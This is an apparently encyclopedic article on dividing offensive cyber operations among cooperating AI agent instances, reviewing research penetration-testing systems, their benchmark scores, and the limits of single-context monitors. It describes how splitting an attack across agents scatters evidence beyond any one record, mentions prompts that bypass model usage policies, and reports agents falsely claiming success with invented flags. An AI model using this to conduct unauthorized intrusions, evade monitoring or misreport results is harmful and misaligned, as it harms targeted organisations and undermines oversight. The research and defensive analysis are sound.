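# Division of labor among cooperating AI instances in offensive cyber operations

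## Attack stages, AI agents and monitors

In offensive cyber operations, division of labor among AI instances means that several running copies of an AI model share the work of breaking into computer systems. One copy may look for targets while another breaks in and a coordinator assigns the tasks. Security researchers build such systems to test defenses, and attackers have used similar ones against real organizations. The subject combines two areas of knowledge that developed separately, how intrusions unfold and how engineers turn a language model into an agent, a program that pursues a goal by using tools and reacting to the results.

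### Penetration tests and crimes

Most of the published research concerns penetration tests, which are authorized attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *CHECK penetration testing* that testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Some testers receive the source code and network plans, while others start with only what the system shows to the outside world. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts its large comparison of AI testing systems to this second, "black-box" case, which is closest to an outside attacker's position. The paper also explains that there is commercial pressure to automate because a thorough test by human experts costs between $2,500 and $50,000, and clients limit about 71% of projects to a single week.

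A security test and a crime can consist of exactly the same keystrokes and differ only in whether the access was authorized. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. The basic offence doesn't require stealing or damaging anything, and it carries up to two years in prison. The US federal statute (published on govinfo) likewise depends on intentional access without authorization, or beyond it. A legitimate test therefore begins with a document that NIST (2008), the US standards institute, calls "rules of engagement", which contains detailed guidelines and limits that both sides settle before the test starts. Someone watching an AI agent probe a server can't tell from its commands whether such a document exists.

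### The stages of a break-in

An attack on a fictional haulage company, Marlow Freight, illustrates the stages. The intruder begins with reconnaissance, reading what the company and its staff have published and noting which of its systems face the internet. The second stage is exploitation, in which the intruder uses a weakness in one of those systems to gain control of a computer in the booking office. That computer holds little of value, so the intruder moves through the network, works out how it fits together, obtains an administrator's password and after some days reaches the server that holds the customer records. In the last stage, exfiltration, the intruder copies those records to a machine outside the company, and Marlow's managers learn of the attack from a ransom note.

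Real intrusions are less orderly. Peng and colleagues point out that a tester who gains new privileges often has to return to reconnaissance because there is now more to see, and that systems with a fixed one-way sequence handle this poorly. The best-known linear scheme, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, has seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal.

Most defenders now describe intrusions with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behavior that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to exercises on MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known attackers, another tried to detect them, and both needed a common vocabulary. The catalogue separates tactics, an attacker's short-term goals, from techniques, the means of reaching them. The first public release in 2015 had 9 tactics and 96 techniques.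 The current version for company networks, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Its new entries include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Older papers list one tactic fewer because MITRE split "Defense Evasion" in two in April 2026. The four stages of the Marlow story cover the 15 tactics roughly as follows, with the goals as MITRE defines them.

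| Stage | ATT&CK tactics and the attacker's goal in each |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance (gather information for planning); Resource Development (set up the means to attack) |
| Exploitation | Initial Access (get into the network); Execution (run malicious code) |
| Movement inside the network | Persistence (keep the foothold); Privilege Escalation (gain higher permissions); Credential Access (steal account names and passwords); Discovery (learn the environment); Lateral Movement (move through it) |
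| Exfiltration and its aftermath | Collection (gather the data of interest); Exfiltration (steal it); Impact (manipulate, interrupt or destroy) |
| Throughout | Stealth (appear normal); Defense Impairment (break the defenders' tools); Command and Control (communicate with the compromised machines) |

Many entries in the catalogue are also routine, legitimate actions. Strom and colleagues give the example of a command that displays a computer's network settings, which attackers use to learn where they are and technicians use to diagnose a faulty connection. An alert at every use would overwhelm the analyst, so Strom and colleagues advise recording such events for later reference instead. Similarly, only the circumstances show whether a login with a valid account is malicious.

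### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can describe a search of Marlow's network but cannot carry one out. To let the model act over many steps, engineers build a scaffold around it, made up of code, tools and memory. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, describe a cycle in which the model chooses an action, a tool such as a command line performs it, and the output comes back as an observation. The scaffold adds both to a running record, which the model reads before choosing again. The AI company Anthropic, in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, shortens this to "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model.

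The running record is the weak point. A model works only from its context, which is everything it can see at a given moment, including its instructions, the record so far and the latest tool output. Context has a maximum size, and performance falls well before the context reaches it. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls what is in its context less accurately as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) rises. Part of the explanation is that in the usual design every token can bear on every other, so *n* tokens give *n*² pairs. Increasing the context from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 raises the number of pairs from a million to a hundred million. The decline is gradual and varies between models.

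Break-ins fill a model's context quickly because security tools print a lot of output, most of it useless. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 81 papers, reports that this problem shaped the field. In the earliest systems, from 2023, a person typed every command and pasted the result back to the model. Researchers then let models use the tools directly, and found that on long jobs their reasoning got worse as the context grew. From 2024, many researchers divided the job among several agents. The newest systems add training by trial and error, with a reward for each verified success.

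A scaffold can also replace a long record with a summary and continue from there, or an agent can write notes to a file and read them back later. The remedy relevant here is using more instances. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own record of what it has been told and has done. Two instances of the same model have identical abilities but no shared memory, so one learns what the other has seen only through a message or a common file. An agent can therefore hand a messy chore to a fresh instance. Anthropic's engineers describe helpers that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

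Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that using several agents takes three to ten times as many tokens as using one for an equivalent task, and warns that many teams build elaborate multi-agent systems when a single agent would have done better. Peng and colleagues add that the original reason for using several instances is weakening because newer models handle long contexts better. The case for several instances increasingly depends on other benefits, such as parallel work and specialization.

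### Copies, specialists and helpers

"Multi-agent" covers arrangements with little in common, and much confusion in discussions of AI attacks comes from running them together.

Copies do the same job on different targets. For example, fifty instances with identical instructions each work on a different haulage company, and Marlow is one of the fifty. The instances hardly need to communicate. Together they can attack more targets, but each is no better at breaking in than it would be alone. Many sources use "swarm" for agents working in parallel toward a shared objective, and the word often means little more than this.

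Specialist instances do different jobs on the same target. One studies Marlow from outside, another gets in, and a third moves through the network. Usually an orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program, splits the goal into tasks, assigns them to sub-agents and collects their reports. Each specialist can have a short list of tools and instructions that fit its job, but information can be lost at each handover. For ordinary software work, Anthropic recommends dividing work only where the contexts are really separate, and advises against splitting successive phases of the same work among agents. When it assigned agents the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, they used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The stages of an intrusion look very much like successive phases of the same work, but an intrusion is not a software project, so the result may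 not carry over.

Helpers serve one agent that keeps the whole plan. The lead agent on the Marlow job might call a fresh instance to condense a long printout, then carry on. Whether this counts as one agent or two is partly a matter of taste. Peng and colleagues found that some designers called a system with a separate summarizer a single agent, while others counted the summarizer as an agent too. The researchers defined an agent as a model with a specific role, its own context window and authority to make decisions. By that definition, some helpers are agents and others are closer to tools.

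An orchestrator can combine these arrangements, for example by sending copies to fifty companies and letting each copy call helpers. It still matters which arrangement a claim is about, because they leave different traces. With copies, one instance's record contains the entire attack on Marlow. With specialists, the attack is spread over several records, none of which need contain all of it. With helpers, the lead agent's record still contains the plan, and a helper's may contain only a routine task.

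### What a monitor reads, and how much at once

A monitor watches what an AI system does and raises an alarm or stops the system. It may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Some monitors read requests, the text that a user or another agent sends to the model. Others read actions, the commands an agent issues and their results. A monitor may also read the reasoning that many models write before they act, which can reveal a purpose that the actions don't. What a monitor can read depends on who runs it; the company that runs the model can in principle read all of this, while Marlow's security staff see only the actions that touch Marlow's network.

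How much material a monitor judges at one time matters as much as what kind of material it is. The unit may be a single action, a conversation, one agent's complete run, or all the activity of an account. A single-context monitor judges one request, conversation or agent run without seeing any other. A cross-agent monitor combines evidence from several agents, sessions or accounts. It must first establish that they belong to the same operation, which the security field would call linking.

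Bouchari and colleagues gave their attacking agent an evaluator, a second model that scored the agent's stated reason for each action and could block the action if the score was low. The evaluator was meant to improve the attack. Because it looked at each action in isolation, it could not reliably tell whether the run as a whole made sense. In another design, the researchers gave it the overall plan to compare against, which allowed better-informed decisions. A safety monitor that sees one step at a time has the same limitation, and attackers do not share their plans with it.

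Making such a monitor more sensitive is a poor solution because it raises the false-positive rate, the share of innocent sessions wrongly flagged. If a provider handles a million sessions a day and a hundred are hostile, a monitor that catches every hostile session and flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones would produce about a thousand false alarms a day, ten for every hostile session. Many of those false alarms would involve authorized penetration testers.

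### Capture the flag

Researchers cannot test experimental agents on real companies, so they mostly use capture-the-flag exercises, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The organizers build a vulnerable system and hide a short string of text, the flag, inside it. Whoever breaks in can read the flag and submit it for a program to check. Bouchari and colleagues used 30 such challenges covering 14 kinds of weakness in web applications. Each ran in its own sealed environment, the agent received only an address, and a run ended after at most 50 steps. Much of the evidence on dividing work among agents comes from this format because it is safe, cheap and repeatable.

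It also makes the agents look more capable than they are. He and colleagues note that the target is usually known in advance and undefended, whereas a real attacker must find a way in while defenders may be watching. The score is normally all or nothing, so an agent that does everything except submit the flag gets the same zero as one that never started. One comparison of an agent's results on old challenges and in live contests found 71 cases in which the agent had recalled a flag from its training data, and removing them cut the average success rate by 29%. Peng and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 open-source systems they tested reported an invented flag at least once.

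Larger tests, called cyber ranges, simulate a whole company network. A survey by He and colleagues, which runs to June 2026, put success on the most realistic multi-machine benchmarks below 10%. Such figures go out of date fast. By July, Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) was describing models that had become too capable for the benchmarks. On December 1, the UK's AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted attack route. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes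 and an estimated $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching.

Because of that last condition, a captured flag shows that an attack worked, but not whether anyone could have noticed it along the way. Whether division of labor among AI instances makes attacks more capable is therefore a separate question from whether it makes them harder to detect, and each needs its own evidence.

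## How research systems assign roles to agents

A designer who assigns one attack to several agents must decide which agent chooses the next step and what information the agents share. Those decisions also determine what each agent never learns, and therefore how far a mistake can spread before something corrects it.

About half of the published systems use a team. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, classed 46 of 100 peer-reviewed papers as multi-agent, though their sample includes defensive work such as writing patches and sorting alerts. In their table of penetration-testing systems, He and colleagues mark 18 of the 34 general-purpose systems as having coordination among agents. The boundary between single-agent and multi-agent systems is loose. He and colleagues mark PentestAgent as multi-agent in the table, but their text discusses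 it under single agents with tools and describes it as a pipeline of four agents.

Nie and colleagues cite 15 multi-agent papers in which a planning agent delegates to agents below it, and only four in which agents of equal standing debate or vote. More often, each agent does its own part of the job and the system combines the results. Roles are far more common than separate agents to fill them, and many of the planners are modules inside a single agent. The survey found a planner in 74% of the papers and an executor in 92%, but an orchestrator in 18% and a verifier, which tests other components' findings, in 14%.

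### One agent for each stage

The most literal way to divide an intrusion is by stage. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with separate roles for reconnaissance, scanning (looking for weaknesses in what reconnaissance found) and exploitation. A planner lays out the work as a task graph, a set of tasks joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one task to another means that the first must finish before the second can start. On the Marlow job, an arrow would run from identifying the software behind the booking site to looking up that software's known flaws, while a check of the mail server could go ahead independently. The planner tracks each task's status and revises the graph when one fails.

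Between stages, a summarizer condenses the results and passes them on. The exploitation agent at Marlow would therefore start from a short list of findings instead of the full scan. If the summary left out an odd setting on one server, the agent would miss it unless it happened to examine that server again.

Kong and colleagues arrived at this arrangement after studying how two of Meta's open-weight Llama models failed without it. Of the 203 failures they classified, 86 came from lost context, in which a model lost track of its instructions or its own earlier findings. In reconnaissance, the share was almost two thirds. The researchers first tried following the five phases of a standard testing guide, but information still went missing because each phase needs results from all the earlier ones, not only the one before it. They then cut the phases to three. The researchers argue for dividing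 the work, but their design history suggests that every additional handover risks losing information.

*PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same stages, called intelligence gathering, vulnerability analysis and exploitation, but handles memory differently. It relies on retrieval, keeping material in a store outside the model's context and searching it when a task calls for it. The next agent therefore has to search for earlier findings instead of receiving them automatically in a summary, and it can't search for a finding it has no reason to expect.

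Errors in one stage of a pipeline affect the later stages. PentestAgent looks for known flaws in the software that the first stage identified, so a wrong identification at Marlow would lead both later stages to pursue a flaw that isn't there. Shen and colleagues warn that a model may invent a result, or write a true one in a form that the next module can't read, and that a single failure of this sort can disrupt the entire test. They want the system to check each output for accuracy and completeness before passing it on.

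### A planner with specialist sub-agents

Other systems divide the work by type of weakness. The best-known early example is HPTSA (hierarchical planning and task-specific agents), which Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) presented in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. It ran on GPT-4 and is now dated, but later papers still use it as the model of a hierarchy.

HPTSA has three levels. A planner explores a website, decides which kinds of attack to try on which pages, and passes instructions to a team manager, which picks from six specialists. Most of the specialists concentrate on one class of web flaw, and one is a generalist that covers whatever the others don't. The researchers gave the specialists background documents on their subjects. The manager reads the records of finished runs and can send a specialist back with more detailed instructions. Each specialist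 receives its own assignment and whatever the manager chooses to add, but it can't see what the others tried.

One run against a website-management program shows what the manager contributes. The manager called the first specialist three times. The specialist stopped early on the first attempt, found a flaw other than the one in the test on the second, and found the right one on the third. Another specialist then failed three times, but its records pointed the manager to the administration pages. A third specialist benefited from those failures only because the manager had read about them and gave it a narrower task on those pages. One of its three attempts succeeded.

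Errors at the upper levels therefore do the most damage. HPTSA never exploited a flaw in alf.io, a ticket-reservation system, because the vulnerable address appeared nowhere on the site, so the system never found the page for a specialist to attack. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hierarchy and chose specialists at random, the success rate for single attempts was 13 times lower. With 14 flaws and five attempts at each, that comes to about one success in 70 attempts.

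The paper's title uses the term "zero-day", which usually refers to a flaw that the public doesn't know about, as *AutoPentest* (2025) points out. The 14 flaws in this test were public and listed in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, but they were new to GPT-4, whose training data ended before their publication. The researchers made sure that the agents did not look them up.

AWE, a more recent system described by Jaswal and Baghel (2026), keeps the specialists but replaces most of the messages with a shared memory. Its orchestrator uses a language model to turn the reconnaissance results into a ranked plan, then calls only the specialists that fit the target. The specialists follow procedures that human experts wrote in advance and use the language model mainly to adapt an attack to what they have observed. They all read and write one record of the operation, which covers earlier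 attempts, the target's defenses and any access gained so far.

A specialist in AWE therefore has much more information than one in HPTSA, but errors in the record become a risk. The orchestrator suppresses attempts that resemble earlier failures, so if one agent wrongly records a route as closed, the others may not try it. AWE also carries lessons from one target to the next, so a wrong lesson can affect later targets. The system can find only the kinds of flaws it has specialists for. Jaswal and Baghel exclude flaws in an application's business rules, such as a shop that accepts a refund twice, because finding them requires understanding what the application is for.

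### A coordinator, workers and a separate validator

Peng and colleagues found that most of the open-source systems they tested had reported an invented flag, which explains the appeal of a validator, a component that checks an attack by carrying it out. David and Gervais (2025) describe a system with a validator, MAPTA, in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*. MAPTA's coordinator holds the plan and decides at each point whether to act itself or give a worker a limited task. When the coordinator finds a suspected weakness, it assembles a demonstration and passes it to the validator, which runs it and returns a pass or fail with the evidence.

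David and Gervais distinguish between the workers' contexts, which are separate, and their computer, which is shared. A worker doesn't see the coordinator's reasoning or the other workers' conversations, but it can use any file, password or scan result that another worker left on the machine. Agents can therefore get information from each other without a message, so the messages alone don't show everything each agent had to work with.

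MAPTA's workers are close to helpers, as the previous section defines them, because one agent keeps the whole plan. If that agent misjudges the target, the workers will competently carry out the wrong tasks. The validator protects against false claims of success, but it can't recover a weakness that no agent proposed. David and Gervais acknowledge that it may also reject a real weakness that appears only under other conditions.

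MAPTA is known for solving 76.9% of the 104 challenges in XBOW, a set of deliberately vulnerable web applications, but its coordinator worked alone in those runs. David and Gervais acknowledge this, noting that the applications were fairly simple, the flag itself proved success, and a single agent seemed sufficient. They used the full team on ten popular open-source applications, with the source code available, where it found 19 vulnerabilities at an average cost of $3.67 per application. Later papers have not always distinguished the coordinator's solo results from the team's. Jaswal and Baghel compare AWE with the 76.9% and describe MAPTA as a multi-agent architecture. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) also summarizes MAPTA by its three roles, although it warns that nobody can credit a score to a system's architecture without running a plain agent on the same model.

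Designers also combine a coordinator with division by stage. Peng and colleagues describe newmapta, in which a manager writes a plan before work begins and assigns agents to gather information, verify weaknesses and exploit them. The verification agent tests each suspected weakness, and the exploitation agent takes over only if the test confirms it. This keeps the exploitation agent from working on weaknesses that aren't real. MAPTA's validator, by contrast, examines the finished attack.

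### Planner, executor and perceptor

The designs so far divide work by stage, by type of weakness or by rank. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, a technical report from Northwestern University, divide it by function. A planner identifies the actions that are currently possible and selects the one most worth taking. An executor turns that action into commands and runs them. A perceptor converts the output, which may be pages of text and error messages, into a form the planner can use.

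None of these components has to be an agent. The planner, for example, can be an ordinary algorithm. If a language model does the planning, it can often read the raw output directly, and the system needs no perceptor. The scheme therefore applies across the other designs, and Wang and colleagues use it to classify ten systems, including VulnBot and PentestAgent. Eight use a language model for planning, usually with a structure such as a task graph to guide it. Nine have some kind of perceptor, and two still need a human operator to carry out the commands.

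Wang and colleagues built their own system, CheckMate, because they found language models unreliable as planners over long jobs, where the models forgot what they had done, repeated steps or skipped them. CheckMate instead uses a classical planner, a much older kind of AI, to decide what to do. The planner keeps a list of facts about the world. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can start, and effects, which are the facts it changes. In the Marlow case, "log in to the customer server" might require the facts "the server is reachable" and "a valid password is known", and its effect would be "the intruder has access to the customer server". The planner looks for a chain of actions in which each one's effects supply what later ones require, and it will find one if it exists in its model of the world.

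Ordinary classical planning assumes that the planner knows everything relevant from the start and that actions always have the expected result. Neither is true of a break-in, so CheckMate uses language models to carry out the actions and translate the results into new facts. The planner then plans again from the updated list of facts.

The parts therefore exchange only short statements, with no history or prose. The planner doesn't receive the output behind a statement and has no way to detect a false one, so if the perceptor misreads a scan and records an unreachable server as reachable, the planner will produce a logically valid plan from a false premise. Classical planning removes errors of logic but not errors of perception, which it may make harder to spot because the resulting plan looks orderly.

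### What the published scores measure

The headline results of these systems are not comparable, although they appear to be. Each row below gives the arrangement that produced the score. For MAPTA, that arrangement differs from the design the paper is known for.

| System and source | What ran | Model | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPTSA, Zhu and colleagues (2024, historical) | Planner, manager and specialists | GPT-4 | 14 web vulnerabilities | 18% on a single attempt, 42% within five |
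| VulnBot, Kong and colleagues | Roles by stage | Llama 3.1-405B | AutoPenBench, 33 tasks | 30.3% |
| PentestAgent, as He and colleagues report it | Roles by stage | OpenAI GPT models | Its authors' own 67 targets | 74.2% |
| MAPTA, David and Gervais | Coordinator alone | GPT-5 | XBOW, 104 challenges | 76.9% |
| AWE, Jaswal and Baghel | Orchestrator and specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | XBOW, 104 challenges | 51.9% |
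| CheckMate, Wang and colleagues | Classical planner with language models | GPT and Claude models | 120 environments from the Vulhub collection | Success rate more than 20% above that of Claude Code, a coding agent |

He et al. report that PentestAgent reached 74.2% on targets its developers had assembled and 21% on AutoPenBench, a benchmark that many groups share. They attribute the 53-percentage-point gap to the choice of benchmark. MAPTA and AWE were tested on the same challenges but ran on different models. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the same designs could do today.

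### Exfiltration, the neglected stage

None of these systems has an agent assigned to exfiltrate data. VulnBot and PentestAgent stop at exploitation. HPTSA's test ended once a researcher had confirmed from the record that the exploit worked. David and Gervais prohibit exfiltration, destructive actions and lasting changes to a system, but they allow MAPTA to prove a weakness by showing that it could read protected data.

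Exfiltration also hardly appears in the surveys as a task to assign and measure, while reconnaissance and exploitation each have dedicated agents in several systems. He and colleagues list the phases of a complete penetration test as reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement and reporting. Nie and colleagues define their penetration-testing category by a similar list, which goes as far as movement through the network. Larger exercises may include some exfiltration that is not counted in the surveys. For example, He and colleagues describe one system, Incalmo, that moves from machine to machine through simulated company networks, and such an exercise could well end with data leaving a server.

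Testers usually don't need to exfiltrate data, because showing that the records were within reach proves the point, and copying a client's customer data would create a new risk. Capture-the-flag exercises reduce this last stage to submitting a short string. But exfiltration is when the victim of a data theft suffers the loss, and when Marlow's staff might notice a large and unusual transfer. The research offers almost no evidence on how a team of agents would share that work, or whether sharing it would make the transfer harder to notice.

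### The dispute over publishing

The researchers who publish these systems argue that defenders need them. David and Gervais cite studies in which up to 40% of AI-generated code contained vulnerabilities, and say that companies now produce software faster than human testers can examine it. They also complain that commercial developers describe their systems only in blog posts, so nobody can check the claims. They released MAPTA's code and results, and repaired 43 XBOW challenges that had stopped working, so that other groups could repeat the tests. They reported the flaws they found in real applications to the people responsible. Shen and colleagues released PentestAgent and its benchmark to support further research, and Jaswal and Baghel published AWE's source code.

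Some of the researchers themselves raise the objection that the same system serves an attacker equally well. Zhu and colleagues wrote that malicious actors could use their ideas, and they withheld HPTSA's code and prompts at OpenAI's request. They did not claim to know whether AI agents would help attackers or defenders more. According to He and colleagues, an autonomous system by Happe and co-authors tested a real company's internal network at a cost competitive with professional testers, and the work raised significant safety concerns about releasing such agents into live environments. Nie and colleagues conclude from the 100 papers they reviewed that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents "whose authority is bounded or whose behavior is auditable".

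Withholding code while publishing the design is a weak safeguard. Zhu and colleagues' paper explains HPTSA's hierarchy in enough detail for a competent team to build a similar system, and within a year *AutoPentest* had described another with specialists under a common lead. In 2024 the choice of model also offered some protection, because HPTSA succeeded only with GPT-4, which OpenAI could monitor or cut off, and failed on every task with the two open-weight models the researchers tried. Kong and colleagues then built VulnBot to work with open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run without a provider's oversight, and their instructions to the agents include a way around the models' usage policies. That independence helps intruders as well as defenders who want to test a network cheaply, and Kong and colleagues do not distinguish between the two when they argue for openness.

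Published scaffolds may be becoming less useful to both sides. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, outperformed every earlier penetration-testing system they compared it with, so a criminal with access to a strong model may gain little from copying an academic design. This weakens the objection to publishing the older systems, but not the objection to publishing one that adds substantially to what the model can do alone. The strength of the objection also depends on whether criminals use such frameworks at all, which can be learned only from records of real attacks.

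## Whether dividing the work improves results

Papers that introduce a team of agents usually claim that it outperforms a single agent. The team often also has better tools, more memory or a larger budget, so the comparison rarely isolates the effect of dividing the work. "Outperforms" can also mean several things. A team attacking Marlow might get in where a single agent never would (peak ability), get in on more of its attempts (reliability), spend less on the model (cost) or finish sooner (speed). A design can do better on one of these measures and worse on another, and the evidence for the four differs a great deal.

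### Peak ability

Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source systems, all running DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, on the same 22 XBOW web challenges (nine easy, nine medium and four hard). As baselines, they added two general coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, each with a short prompt and a terminal. Every system tried every challenge twice and earned 2, 3 or 5 points per flag, depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130. More than 15 people spent four months reading over 1,500 logs by hand, including those from follow-up experiments.

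| System | Arrangement | Score (of 130) | Minutes per solved medium task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Explorer, then parallel solvers | 88 | 10 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Team sharing two graphs | 83 | 54 |
| XBow-Competition | One agent in practice | 77 | 15 |
| SickHackShark | Team with shared notes | 77 | 34 |
| Kimi CLI (baseline) | One agent | 72 | 17 |
| Claude Code (baseline) | One agent | 69 | 11 |
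| Tinyctfer | One agent | 68 | 9 |
| CyberStrikeAI | One agent in practice | 55 | 15 |
| newmapta | Manager and agents by stage | 54 | 146 |
| H-Pentest | Three planners and an executor | 48 | 12 |
| Cruiser | Executor and reflector | 42 | 5 |
| CHYing | Planner, main agent and executors | 40 | 9 |
| sub-agent-autopt | Planner and executor | 32 | 41 |
| VulnBot | Roles by stage | 27 | 75 |
| PentestGPT | Modules around a task tree | 18 | none solved |

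Three of the top six frameworks used a single agent, and they rank in the same places when only the easy and medium tasks are counted. Two of the three were designed with another agent, a summarizer in CyberStrikeAI and a sub-agent in XBow-Competition, but the logs show that neither ever ran. The two baselines outscored nine of the 13 specialized systems. Tinyctfer, which runs on Claude Code, scored one point lower than Claude Code alone, partly because it makes the model write a Python script for tests that need only a single command.

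Teams nevertheless got the two highest scores, so the number of agents alone predicts little. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the difference to information that gets lost or confused between agents. H-Pentest's three planners gave its executor conflicting advice. In sub-agent-autopt, the executor reported so little after a failure that the planner often set almost the same task again. CHYing's planner offered two routes each time, and the main agent often simply took the one with the higher rating.

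LuaN1aoAgent avoids much of this by having its agents write to two shared graphs, one of tasks and one of findings and how they relate to each other. CTFSOLVER mostly avoids communication. One agent explores the site and suggests lines of attack, then several identically configured agents each pursue one suggestion until one agent succeeds. Peng and colleagues consider this second phase closer to several single agents running in parallel than to teamwork, so CTFSOLVER's result, the best in their comparison, is weak support for specialist roles.

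Bouchari and colleagues isolated the effect of roles more directly. They built a single agent on GPT-5, then added an evaluator, then a planner with a reconnaissance step, and gave each version three attempts at each of 30 challenges. All three versions solved 19 at least once, so the extra roles did not raise the total. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, also solved 19, with only one attempt at each. The single agent solved nine when it ran on the older GPT-4.1, ten fewer than with GPT-5.

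The designs also failed on the same kinds of challenge. Some attacks needed a web browser, which none of the agents had. Another depended on a race condition, a flaw that appears only when two actions arrive at almost the same moment. Parallel agents seem well suited to this attack, but the three GPT-5 designs could act only in sequence, and Claude Code, which can start sub-agents, did not recognize that the task required simultaneous actions.

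*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reports a large gain in peak ability from a five-role team called CAESAR, tested on 25 capture-the-flag tasks. With GPT-5, the team succeeded in 45% of runs and a single agent in 10%, and the team also did better with three other models. But CAESAR keeps checked lessons from one run to the next, and the researchers ran each task five times. On the reverse-engineering tasks, the team's success rate was near zero in the first run, no better than the single agent's, and reached about 80% by the fifth. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning across repeated attempts at the same task, which a single agent that kept notes could also do. The single-agent runs also involved a human operator, and their average times reached 86 minutes on some tasks despite a stated limit of one hour. The comparison is worth repeating with an autonomous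 single agent that has the same memory.

### Reliability

The case for teams is stronger when they are judged by how often they succeed. The three GPT-5 designs tested by Bouchari and colleagues had the same best result, but some reached it more often than others.

| Design | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs (of 90) | Average cost | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
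| Executor alone | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 | 337 seconds |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 | 799 seconds |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 | 926 seconds |

An attacker with one attempt per target would have captured 15 flags on average with the lone executor and almost 18 with the full team. The difference is only eight runs in 90, so another set of runs could easily shrink it, but the average rises at each stage from lone executor to full team. Judging by the logs, this may be because the lone agent tended to lose track of what it was doing, while a plan gave the executor something to return to. In one failed run, the lone agent had found a way past a site's filter by step 31, then spent most of its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag.

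The evaluator was more useful when it could see the planner's strategy. Without a plan, it rejected 5% of steps on easy tasks and 18% on hard ones, and on failed tasks the evaluator and executor tended to get stuck in a loop of rejection and retry. When it could compare each action with the planner's strategy, its rejection rate stayed between 11% and 15%, and its rejections more often put the executor back on course. Adding the evaluator without a plan still coincided with an increase from 12 to 14 in the number of tasks solved every time, so judging single actions had some value.

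Teams can also be less reliable than a single agent when their components do not share results. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) compared three general models with three modular systems, which divide the work among components. Across seven kinds of task, the modular system PenHeal needed human help least often, at five times, and AutoAttacker, also modular, needed it most often, at 49. GPT-4 on its own needed help 23 times. Systems with fragmented memory repeated commands they had already completed, because one component's results never reached another.

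Huang and colleagues then tested five additions to the modular systems, including a shared memory and messages between agents. They report that the additions significantly improved performance, particularly in complex tasks with many steps. This is good evidence about how to improve a divided system but weaker evidence for dividing the work at all, since a single agent already has all its findings in one record until that record grows too long. The study also used old models, and all six systems failed every task that required intercepting live network traffic.

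Invented results also make agents less reliable. An agent stops working once it accepts a false flag, even if it was close to the real one. Peng and colleagues write that eight systems invented flags, the figure given earlier, but their table lists six systems and 28 cases. The figure of eight may include CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition, which reported false flags after the researchers gave them different models. Three systems decoded a scrambled joke on one site's home page and took it for the flag. In other cases, the error came from the surrounding program, which searched the model's output for text in the format of a flag, found a placeholder the model had written, and ended the run.

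Both single agents and teams made these mistakes. CHYing, a team, made them on nine of the 22 challenges, and Tinyctfer, a single agent, on five. More agents help only if one of them, or an ordinary program, tests the claim independently. In a design where the first reported success stops all the other agents, an unchecked false flag would end the whole team's work.

### Cost and speed

In the GPT-5 comparison, the full team cut the average cost per challenge by 34% but took nearly three times as long. The saving is surprising given Anthropic's estimate that several agents use three to ten times as many tokens as one. Part of the explanation is that Bouchari and colleagues added supervision to a single executor instead of running several at once. Successful runs took about 11 steps in every design, but failed runs varied much more. The lone agent often continued to the 50-step limit, while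 the planned version usually stopped at around 40. The team saved money mainly by failing less often and stopping sooner when it failed. Each run took longer because the planner and evaluator ran even on tasks that didn't need them.

The logs of Peng and colleagues show why making fewer calls to a model does not always save tokens. A single agent rereads its whole record at each call, so it might read 10,000 tokens per call early in a run and 40,000 later. Agents with separate contexts make more calls but read less each time. On medium tasks, XBow-Competition and Tinyctfer made fewer calls than CTFSOLVER and LuaN1aoAgent but used nearly as many tokens. SickHackShark used far more tokens than its number of calls would suggest, because its software repeatedly put long reports and about 7,000 tokens of tool instructions back into the context.

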